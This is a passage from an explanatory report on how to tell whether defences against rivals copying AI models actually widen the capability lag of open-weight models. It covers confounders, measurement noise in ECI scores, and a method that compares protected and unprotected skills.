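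The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking as of October 2026. Developers protect hacking skills more strictly than most, so the lag could mean that protection works, but rivals may also have put less effort into those skills.

The lag may have grown from three months to four for reasons unrelated to defences. Chinese companies may have fallen further behind in computing power, American developers may have improved faster, or some companies may have stopped publishing their best weights. A defence could also work without changing the lag, for example if it delayed copiers by two months while new chips sped them up by two months. Copying can also hide how far behind a rival's own research is. Wildeford and Bearman compare this with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

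The measurements are also too imprecise to show a modest effect. If an 8-point gap in ECI takes six months to close, a one-month delay corresponds to about 1.3 points. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, is almost 11 points wide, from 148.4 to 159.3.

A better use of these data would be to compare skills. If a defence protects one skill and leaves another open, an evaluator can estimate its effect as

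(change in lag for the protected skill) − (change in lag for the open skill)

If the lag in the protected skill grows from six months to eight after the defence begins, while the lag in the open skill grows from four to five, the estimated effect of the defence is one month. Comparing the two skills removes influences that affect both equally, such as a general shortage of chips. It doesn't remove the effect of a rival deciding to work harder on one of them, which strong defences may cause.
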